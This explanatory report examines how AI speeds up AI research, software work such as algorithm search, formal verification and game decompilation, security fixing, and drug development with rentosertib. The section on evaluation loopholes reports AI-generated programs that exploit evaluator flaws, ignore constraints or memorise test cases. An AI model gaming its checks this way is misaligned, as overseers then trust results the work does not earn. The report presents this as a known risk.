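AI systems are also weak at debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, OpenAI's model from September 2026, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Earlier that year, Anthropic and OpenAI reported low pass rates on complex debugging problems for models that beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems. A likely reason is that a model working on an optimisation problem gets a score after every attempt, while a bug in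 a training run may show up only as a trained model that is slightly worse than it should be.

### How much more productive researchers are

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects three widely quoted figures for how much AI helps the people who build it.

| Figure | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2 times | METR's 2026 survey of technical workers | The workers estimated their own gains |
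| About 4 times | Anthropic's survey of its staff about Claude Mythos Preview | Self-assessed, and very likely too high |
| About 8 times | Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | Counts code, whatever it is worth |

People are poor judges of their own speed, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed. Surveys also leave it unclear what respondents are comparing. Someone who finishes four times as many small analyses may count that as a fourfold gain, even if most were not worth doing before AI made them easy.

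The code count avoids this problem but is a less direct measure of research progress. Kwa calculates that the eightfold increase amounts to less than a doubling in the pace of progress. All three figures indicate an increase, but none measures how much sooner a better model arrives.

### When progress would sustain itself

If a better model speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research again. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this loop must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

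They describe the loop using algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a laboratory needs to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 by 2026. For capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score from the research group Epoch AI. The loop then depends on three elasticities:

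- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one per cent. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 (the number e) adds 6.5 points to the index, so tripling it adds about seven.
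- The response of research effort to capability is the proportional gain in research effort when a laboratory's models improve by one point. There is almost no direct evidence on this.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than one:

1 × 6.5 × (response of research effort to capability) > 1

The last elasticity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by that much.

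To see why this is enough, suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples and adds seven points to the index. If each point raises research effort by just over 15%, research effort also triples. Laboratories have needed to triple their effort each year to keep efficiency growing at the same pace. Until now they have done so by adding people and chips, but here the better model would provide the extra effort. A larger gain per point would speed up progress, while a smaller one would slow it down unless the laboratory kept adding people and chips.

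Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time. If staff have become four times as productive since then, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09. At the threshold rate, a 16-point increase would have made them nearly twelve times as productive.

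The 9% is probably too high for the whole period, because it relies on the fourfold self-assessment, which describes only people's work, and research has other inputs. If the pace of progress has an elasticity of 0.55 to labour, as in the estimate Kwa used, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies the pace by 2.1, or about 5% a point. However, the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average since early 2025 would not show. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

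The threshold is just as uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
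| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training, the value used above | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development, a 2026 estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row the threshold falls below 9%, which would mean AI progress was already sustaining its own acceleration. But research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than efficiency, the return to research is lower than calculated and the threshold is higher.

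Chan and colleagues cite separate estimates for three branches of AI research, with central values for the return between 1.2 and 1.9. These would put the threshold between 13% and 8%. In two of the branches, however, the plausible range extends well below 1. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to better algorithms may have come from more chips.

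The calculation leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more chips and data that help to make still better models. This second loop could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop were too weak to do so on its own, but it would work more slowly, limited by how fast companies can raise money and build data centres.

### Experimental compute

The main suspected limit on the research loop is experimental compute, the computing power that laboratories use for trial runs. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and about 10% for the final training of its models. Even if AI could write any program instantly, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run.

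Another estimate from 2024 puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. In Jones's model, with θ at −1, AI that did all the researchers' work for free would make progress at most 2.25 times as fast, or 1.5 times if the laboratory could not spend the saved salaries on more chips. These limits assume that θ is −1 for researchers and chips, which nobody has established.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can replace experimental compute. They looked at how laboratories changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. If laboratories can easily make up for fewer trial runs with more thinking, millions of artificial researchers would be very useful even with a fixed supply of chips; otherwise, most of them would be idle, waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe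 the results as inconclusive.

If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the same stock of chips can run fewer and fewer useful experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude that, in this case, the limited data suggest software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove the limit, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and final training runs by the same proportion.

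The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can replace large ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large models a lot but small models only modestly, so small experiments could miss a similar idea. But researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and better methods might extend this. Laboratories could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour instead.

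The main counter-argument is that better-chosen experiments need less compute. A researcher who learns as much from one run as others learn from two has in effect doubled the supply of chips. On TasteVal, this efficiency has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the capabilities index. Jaffe and Sherburn convert that to ln 2 / 4.6, or about 0.151 a point, and add it to Cunningham and colleagues' model. For a laboratory in which AI directs every experiment, acceleration then sustains itself if

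0.151 × (share of spending on experiments) + γ × (share on AI researchers) > 0.154

where γ (gamma) measures how much a more capable AI researcher is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Its estimated value is between 0.15 and 0.3.

Suppose γ is 0.225, the middle of that range. A laboratory that employs no people and splits its budget equally between experiments and AI researchers has a total of 0.188, which is above the threshold. If people, experiments and AI researchers each take a third of the budget, the total is 0.125, and the acceleration fades. So better choices of experiment could make a large difference, but mainly once almost no people are involved.

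The extra term relies on a recent trend in eight tasks, each run on a single chip. Company laboratories use thousands of chips at once, but experiments run in parallel can't use one another's results to decide what to test next. Jaffe and Sherburn also found some sign that more thinking can replace experiments. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between runs, it became 1.38 times as efficient, for 53% more total cost, but the uncertainty range included no gain.

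Final training runs add another delay because they can take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far a model can be improved this way.

### Why the gains may stay narrow

For AI research to accelerate, models need to get better at improving algorithms, but not equally better at running a hospital or designing a vaccine trial. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate even if broad ones do not.

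The main reason to expect AI systems to help build better AI is that models improve fastest where a computer can check the result. In mathematics and programming, a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the successful ones without waiting for a person. Much of AI research works the same way, because a program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate. In biology, the check may be an experiment on living cells, which is slower, costs more and gives noisier results.

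The same divide exists in AI research. Checking whether a change makes a model run faster takes few resources, but checking whether a new design will still work in the largest models takes many. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's computing costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the cost of that process to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the easy part has little room left for improvement.

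Safety research could fall behind for a similar reason. The automated alignment researchers succeeded on failures that already had benchmarks, but they would have no score to optimise for a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues add that some serious failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so testing each fix would take far longer than half an hour. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

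Narrow progress could still spread to other fields. A system aimed only at raising benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Either would help in fields such as biology, where data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think that without such a discovery, there could be breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields progress slowly.

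## Software: products that a computer can check

A computer can run a new program seconds after an AI system writes it, and can often check whether the program works. Testing it doesn't require growing cells or melting an alloy, and a failed attempt costs a few cents. If AI can shorten the whole path from a question to a product in any field, it is most likely to do so in software.

### The loop

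AI systems exploit this advantage with a simple loop. A language model proposes a program, an automatic check runs and scores it, and the best programs go back to the model as starting points for the next attempt. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to systems research, the branch of computer science that looks for better ways to run networks, databases and data centres. More than a third of papers at the field's top conferences offer a faster or cheaper algorithm as their main contribution. Researchers can easily test such an algorithm by running it on typical work and measuring the time or cost.

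Their main tool was OpenEvolve, an open-source version of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Each turn of the loop has four steps:

1. The software builds a prompt from the problem description, the existing code, and some earlier attempts with their scores.
2. One or more language models rewrite the code.
3. An evaluator runs the new code on recorded workloads and returns a score, along with any error messages.
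4. The software stores the attempt and selects which ones to include in the next prompt.

The loop ends when a score is high enough, the money runs out or a researcher stops it. OpenEvolve keeps a varied set of programs as well as the top scorer, because a weak program may contain an idea that proves useful later. In one task, the idea that led to a fivefold gain in speed made some results worse at first.

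The loop runs fast mainly because the evaluator is usually a simulator, which can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system. The search that produced the fivefold gain used a 168-line simulator and made 300 attempts in about five hours. It cost less than $10 in total, so such a search is affordable even if most attempts fail. The same method can write forecasting programs if there are past records to score them against.

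### An example: renting cheap computers

Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, for 60% to 90% less than the normal price, but can take them back at any moment. A job that moves to another machine loses time while the new one gets ready. The problem is to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible.

The best published method, from a prizewinning 2024 paper, compares the job's progress with a steady pace. If the job has fallen behind, it must take any available machine, even a spot machine that may be taken away minutes later. When spot machines come and go quickly, the job loses time to each move and gets little done.

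Cheng and colleagues gave OpenEvolve the simulator from the 2024 paper, a 30% sample of the recorded histories of spot machine availability, and a simpler program to start from. Any program that missed a deadline was invalid. Within 90 attempts, the programs were tracking how often spot machines had been available recently. By attempt 180, they had a safety margin that changed with the stability of the supply. The best program, from attempt 389, sometimes leaves an available spot machine unused and waits if the supply looks unstable and the deadline is far enough away.

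On the full set of histories, this program saved 7% more than the published method on average, and up to 16.7% more in individual cases. The search took five hours and cost less than $20.

The team tried 11 tasks. By its figures, the loop beat the comparison program in nine, matched it in one and did worse in one. Some of the comparison programs were easy to beat. For example, nobody had published a solution to the spot-machine problem with several regions, so the team adapted the single-region method to compare against. In a database task, the loop rediscovered the best published algorithm, probably because the language models had seen the paper in training. But the models date from 2025, and different students ran the tasks without much tuning, so current systems would probably do better.

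### How much of a research project the loop replaces

Cheng and colleagues also asked 31 doctoral students in systems research how they spend their time. Designing algorithms took 21.5% of their time and evaluating them took 20.1%. The loop replaces these two stages but does not choose the problem, build the simulator or write the paper.

By Amdahl's law, making 41.6% of a project instantaneous makes the whole project 1/(1 − 0.416), or about 1.7, times as fast. The project therefore less than doubles in speed, even though the loop can cut weeks of design to an afternoon. The reported five hours also exclude describing the problem and preparing the evaluator, which took between a few hours and a few days. The 1.7 is a rough limit, since it comes from the estimates of a few students at one university. It also covers only the time saved by the loop itself. Coding assistants can help build simulators,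 and a researcher who saves time on one project can start another.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for every input, whereas a test checks only the inputs that somebody tries. A small program called a proof checker examines each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this suits language models very well because it does not matter if they write nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again.

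The usual obstacle to formal verification was labour. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

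The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes how the project automatically turned these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including an overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

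Comparing 123 libraries with one kernel makes the gain look larger than it is, because the library proofs establish less. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. The library proofs show that certain test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). A compression library that always returned the wrong file could pass if the test didn't compare the files.

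The guarantees also cover only 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They apply to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, and most servers use other processors. So 20 person-years is a fair measure of how much work proofs used to take, but dividing it by the time Claude took would not give a speed-up for the same job.

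Other work is closing the gap. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, a result much closer to what the seL4 team proved. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete program running under Linux on x86, the processor family in most servers and many personal computers. Human experts guided the AI models in that work.

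### Rebuilding video games

Studios sell games as machine code, which a computer can run but people can barely read. Hobbyists reconstruct readable source code to move an old game to a new machine, modify it or look for glitches. In the strictest form of this work, matching decompilation, the reconstructed source must compile to exactly the same machine code as the original game.

The original game therefore serves as a ready-made test, more complete than the tests most products have. An AI system can rewrite one function, compile it, compare the result with the original byte by byte, and try again wherever they differ.

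The administrator of decomp.dev, a site that hosted tools for video game reverse-engineering projects and tracked their progress, wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra have made the work far easier, though the administrator still credits human guidance and code review. Nobody has timed the same game with and without AI, so the size of the speed-up is unknown. In October 2026 the administrator announced that the site would close because AI had broken the community aspect of the work.

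The complaints also show the limits of the test. Matching machine code proves that a reconstruction is exact, but not that people can understand it or that a port, a version of the game for a different machine, will work. According to Koebler, opportunists took source code that volunteers had reconstructed and rushed out ports that barely worked. A port has no original that it should match exactly, so somebody has to play it to check that it works.

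### Whole projects for paying clients

Both cases had an automatic check, which much paid work lacks. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including animations, architectural plans, data analyses and small games. The median project took the freelancer about 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

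The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The index is a better guide to finished products than most benchmarks, because a project counts only if the whole result is acceptable. But only a minority of the projects are software. The client had already decided what to ask for and written it down. The index leaves out work that requires a team or conversations with the client, and nobody has to maintain the result a year later.

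A success rate is not a speed-up, because somebody must find out which results are good. Suppose that the agent's own time is negligible, that checking a result takes a tenth as long as doing the project by hand, and that a person redoes every failure from scratch. The time per project, as a fraction of the time without AI, is then

0.1 + (1 − success rate).

At a success rate of 2.5% this comes to 1.075, so using the agent wastes time. At 41.3% it is 0.687, and the work goes about 1.5 times as fast. The agent starts to save time once its success rate exceeds the share of time spent on checking. That share, a tenth, is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how a tool can go from wasting time to saving it within a year.

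### METR's trials with programmers

In METR's first trial, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers about 20% slower. The sixteen programmers brought 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They accepted less than 44% of the code it generated, and spent time reading and correcting it. They also knew their projects extremely well, including unwritten conventions that the models had no access to. The result was good evidence of how those tools affected those experts, but it is now out of date, and it never showed that AI slows down programmers in general.

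In METR's second trial, unlike the first, the raw results suggested that AI saved time. Programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each group included zero. By then programmers could use agents that edited many files, ran the tests and corrected their own mistakes, whereas the earlier tools mostly produced code for a person to check.

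The better tools also made the trial harder to run. Some programmers refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. If AI would cut one task from ten hours to one and another from two hours to just under two, programmers are more likely to hold back the first. If they do, the trial measures only the second. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers got less money in return for giving up AI.

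Measuring the time spent on a task also became difficult. A programmer may start an agent on one task, work on another while it runs, and return later. The time from start to finish then overstates how long the programmer worked on the first task, and the time they did spend on it is hard to record. Future trials could randomly assign whole projects or teams, but they would need many more people, and few companies would agree to take AI away from half their staff.

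### Deciding what to build, and how to test it

When code takes little effort to write, more of the work is deciding what the code should do. Copying an existing product is the easiest way to skip this step. Koebler describes AI-written clones of Adobe's creative software and Microsoft Office that mostly work. The makers of a clone can answer thousands of questions about what each button should do by looking at the original, and they can compare their version with it. The company that designed the original had to settle those questions with users, as the makers of a new product still must.

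Even a precise score contains a judgement about what matters. One of Cheng and colleagues' tasks was to reorder a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. The score was

0.5 × (share reused) + 0.5 × 1/(1 + running time in seconds).

A program that reuses 60% and takes three seconds scores 0.425, while one that reuses 50% and takes one second scores 0.5, so the loop would prefer the second. But if the language model then runs for an hour, the two seconds saved matter far less than the lost reuse. The loop will optimise whichever formula it is given, so a person has to notice that the formula is wrong.

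A related problem is that programs can exploit loopholes in the tests. The common failures that Cheng and colleagues list include programs that exploited flaws in the evaluator, ignored a constraint or memorised the test cases. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI agents are particularly good at finding such loopholes in simulators. They recommend using simulations to filter ideas before a real test, not to replace it. For software, the real test may be a month of live traffic.

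Logic bugs are cases where software breaks a rule that its developers may never have written down, without causing an error. For example, an online shop might lose money because its software lets a customer use the same coupon twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. Such methods could extend automatic checking to some unwritten rules, although a person may still have to decide whether a strange behaviour is a bug or intended.

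### Review

Having a person read every line of AI-written code limits how fast a team can release it. Kleppmann would replace that reading with proofs, and would then trust the code more than code written by hand. This would remove a lot of work, but somebody must still check that the proof is about the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the assumptions behind them. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it follows from the fact that a proof shows only that code meets its specification. If the specification for the shop does not mention coupons, the proof will not find the coupon bug.

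A verified program can also fail because of the software it runs on. The essay *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzz test of a verified program for zlib compression. The test found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language the proof was written in. The program needs that runtime to run, but the proof, though sound, did not cover it. Specifications are usually much shorter than the code they describe, so reviewing them should still save time, as long as the reviewers also know what the proof leaves out.

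### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Security is the clearest example of what happens when AI speeds up one step but not the next. Anthropic (2026) publishes a ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) recorded the ledger's counts in May, so readers can follow the gap between the two steps over five months.

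| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they had reviewed by November, so the main problem is a shortage of people rather than the quality of the findings. Anthropic says human review limits the rate of disclosure. It now sends many findings straight to maintainers, the people who look after each project, without an outside check. This moves work to the maintainers, who have to reproduce the flaw, choose a fix that breaks nothing else and release a new version.

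Between May and November, maintainers fixed about 100 of these flaws a month, while Anthropic reported about 650 new ones a month. The share of reported flaws with a fix rose from 6% to 12%, but the number still open grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, even if Anthropic reported no more.

These rates are approximate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company removed many duplicates from the November counts. Fixes lag behind reports, so some of the open flaws are recent, and the most serious ones may get attention first. Even so, a model that found flaws ten times faster would add to the queue of unfixed flaws and do little for the software's users.

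AI can also help with repairs, as Claude did by preparing fixes for the 123 libraries, but a maintainer still has to trust each fix. Proofs could make that easier for crashes and memory errors, where the specification is simple and the same for every program. They will help less with flaws in file permissions, because the correct permissions depend on what each project intends.

### Adoption

A fix protects nobody until people install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when the maintainers release a corrected version, but notes that this does not guarantee that the version will be widely installed. A hospital or a bank may first have to test it with dozens of other programs, and a device in a factory may not get it at all. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists the same difficulty for verified software, because users may keep the old code even after somebody has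 paid for the proof.

New products stand to gain more from faster coding than repairs do. A developer can release an app the day it is finished and hear what users dislike within hours, so for a small program with willing users, the whole process may speed up almost as much as the coding. For software inside a large organisation, the time goes into moving old data, retraining staff and getting security approval, and faster coding does little to shorten those tasks.

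## Drugs: rentosertib from target to late-stage trial

Drugs take much longer to test than software because companies have to give them to patients and wait. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a good case for working out how much AI can shorten drug development. AI helped choose both the protein the drug acts on and the molecule itself, and the drug is now in its last stage of testing.

Insilico developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Without treatment, about half of patients die within two to three years. Three drugs are approved, but according to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, they only slow the disease.

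New drugs normally go through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests whether the drug is safe and how the body handles it, often in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for a suitable dose and the first evidence that the drug helps patients. Phase 3 tests it in many more patients, usually for longer. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether doctors may prescribe it.

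### Choosing the target

Most drugs act on one protein, known as the target. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software, PandaOmics, searched for a target. The software combined molecular data from the tissue of IPF patients, such as which genes were unusually active, with maps of how proteins interact and the text of scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. It scored each gene using several methods, then merged the scores into one ranked list.

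Insilico tested the approach by training the models on data from before a certain date and checking whether they could predict which targets drug companies later pursued. This is a sensible test, but it measures how well the models predict the industry's interests, and companies often pursue targets that turn out to be useless.

People also narrowed the search by restricting the list to kinases, a family of enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and filtering it for novelty and for proteins that a small molecule could block. A kinase called TNIK ranked first. Cancer researchers already knew it well, and earlier work had linked it to several of the processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF. The software therefore found a new use for a known protein, a connection that a human expert could also have made.

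### Designing the molecule

Other researchers had already worked out the shape of the part of TNIK that a drug would need to block. Insilico gave this shape to a second program, Chemistry42, to generate molecules that would fit the pocket where the enzyme binds its fuel. The molecules had to form a bond at one specific point and reach into a deeper cavity next to the pocket, which makes a drug less likely to block other kinases.

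The company selected molecules that looked new, easy to make and suitable as medicines, then synthesised and tested them. Ren and colleagues report that the first rounds produced molecules that bound TNIK strongly but would have made poor drugs, because they barely dissolved, were broken down too fast by liver enzymes, and interfered with enzymes that process other medicines. Further rounds of redesign fixed these problems and led to rentosertib, which reduced scarring in mice and rats.

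Choosing the target and arriving at rentosertib took about 18 months. PandaOmics and Chemistry42 were closer to prediction tools than to AI research systems, because people set the filters, made the molecules and ran the experiments.

The molecule blocks TNIK more strongly than it blocks any other kinase in the company's tests, but at higher concentrations it also blocks several others that contribute to scarring. If rentosertib works, some of the benefit could come from blocking these other kinases. Success would therefore be good evidence for the drug but slightly weaker evidence that the software chose the right target.

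### The phase 2a trial

After phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers, one of them with 78 people, Insilico began a small phase 2 trial in China. *AI Meets IPF*, the company's account of the results it published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, describes the design. Between June 2023 and early 2024, 22 sites enrolled 71 patients and assigned them at random to four groups. Seventeen patients took a placebo, and the other three groups, with 18 patients each, took rentosertib at doses of 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day and 60 mg once a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and about half of the patients were also taking one of the older approved drugs.

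The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a full breath. FVC falls as scarring spreads. In the 60 mg group it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while in the placebo group it fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6).

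The two groups therefore differed by about 119 millilitres. If we treat the two averages as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −10 to 250 millilitres, which narrowly includes zero. Individual measurements were also very noisy. In two patients, two readings taken before treatment differed by more than 600 millilitres, five times the difference between the groups. The 60 mg group also had the most encouraging result of the three doses, so some of its lead is probably luck.

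The same group had the most serious side effects. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports serious adverse events in 7 of the group's 18 patients, compared with 3 of 17 on the placebo. These numbers are too small to prove that the drug caused the difference, but liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive. The trial's results were enough to justify a larger trial, which Insilico's researchers also called for.

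### The phase 3 trial

Insilico announced the phase 3 trial in July 2026. Chung (2026) reports in *AI-designed Drug Rentosertib Advances Into Phase III Trial for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* that 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast their FVC declines over a year. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose.

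A full year of treatment will show whether an early gain lasts, but the trial is small for this disease. Bristol Myers Squibb tested another IPF drug, admilparant, for 52 weeks in about 1,255 adults, split equally among two doses and a placebo. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the 60 mg dose significantly improved FVC compared with the placebo, while the 120 mg dose missed statistical significance. Each comparison involved about 840 patients. Insilico's trial has 320, so it can reliably detect only a larger benefit.

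In phase 2a, 22 sites enrolled 71 patients in nine months, or about 0.36 patients per site per month. At that rate, 47 centres would need 19 months to enrol 320 patients, and the last of them would finish treatment in spring 2029. Analysis and regulatory review would follow. Patients outside China may wait longer, because a separate phase 2a trial was still enrolling in the US in 2025, and Scrip's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company plans another, larger US trial after it.

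Gaps between trials also lengthen development. The last phase 2a patient finished in August 2024, and the first phase 3 patient started about two years later. That gap was longer than the 18 months it took to find the target and design the drug.

### How much time AI can save before trials

According to *AI Meets IPF*, the industry usually takes 2.5 to 4 years to get from the start of a project to a molecule worth preparing for trials. Insilico took 18 months for rentosertib and now averages 13 months. The task speed-up for rentosertib is therefore 1.7 to 2.7. Insilico chose both the projects and the industry baseline, so the comparison may overstate the speed-up, but a saving of 1 to 2.5 years is plausible.

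Rentosertib reached human testing about 30 months after the project began, so the final laboratory and animal studies took about another year. If we add that year to the industry's usual time, a conventional drug spends 3.5 to 5 years in development before anybody takes it. The pharmacologist David Siderovski told Fortune (2025) that the whole process takes ten years. Amdahl's law then gives the most that AI could achieve by reducing everything before human trials to zero:

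10 / (10 − 3.5) ≈ 1.5 and 10 / (10 − 5) = 2

The drug would arrive after 5 to 6.5 years instead of ten, at most twice as fast. If we apply rentosertib's actual saving to the same ten years, the whole process becomes 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast.

The maximum speedup is lower where trials take longer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* quotes an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of cancer trials. With 3.5 to 5 years of earlier work, the whole project takes 14.3 to 15.8 years. Doing the earlier work instantly would make the project only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

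### What fewer failures would do

Most drugs that enter trials never reach patients. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* quotes an industry analysis of 7,455 drug programmes between 2006 and 2015. It calculated the chance of approval by multiplying the success rates of four steps:

chance of approval = phase 1 × phase 2 × phase 3 × regulatory review

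The overall chance of approval was 9.6%, so companies had to start trials of about ten drugs for each one approved. Phase 2 had the lowest success rate, 30.7%. Other estimates of the overall chance are similar or slightly higher. For example, Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence* cites a study of more than 21,000 compounds that put it at 13.8%.

In August 2026, *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* published an analysis by the chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues of where AI could help most. Shaywitz (2026), a co-author, explains in *AI in Drug R&D* that they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost or chance of success at each stage of development. Improving the chance of success in trials, especially in phase 2, had the largest effect. In an essay for the OECD, Szalay presents an earlier version of this exercise, based on a previous paper by Bender. That version calculates the savings from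 a 20% cut in either the failure rate or the cost of each phase, whichever helps more.

Phase 2 matters so much because about 69% of the industry's drugs that reach it fail there. If a fifth of those failures became successes, the phase 2 success rate would rise from 30.7% to 44.6%. The chance of approval would rise from 9.6% to 13.9%, so the same trials would produce 45% more approved drugs. The other three steps have an average success rate of about 68%, so a fifth fewer failures at one of them would produce only about 9% more approved drugs.

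A failure in phase 2 is also expensive, because the company has by then paid for the discovery, the animal studies and the phase 1 trial. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023) puts the cost of bringing one new drug to market at about $2.5 billion, including failures. Raising the success rate in phase 2 would reduce by about 31% the number of drugs that companies must discover and take through the first two phases for each approval.

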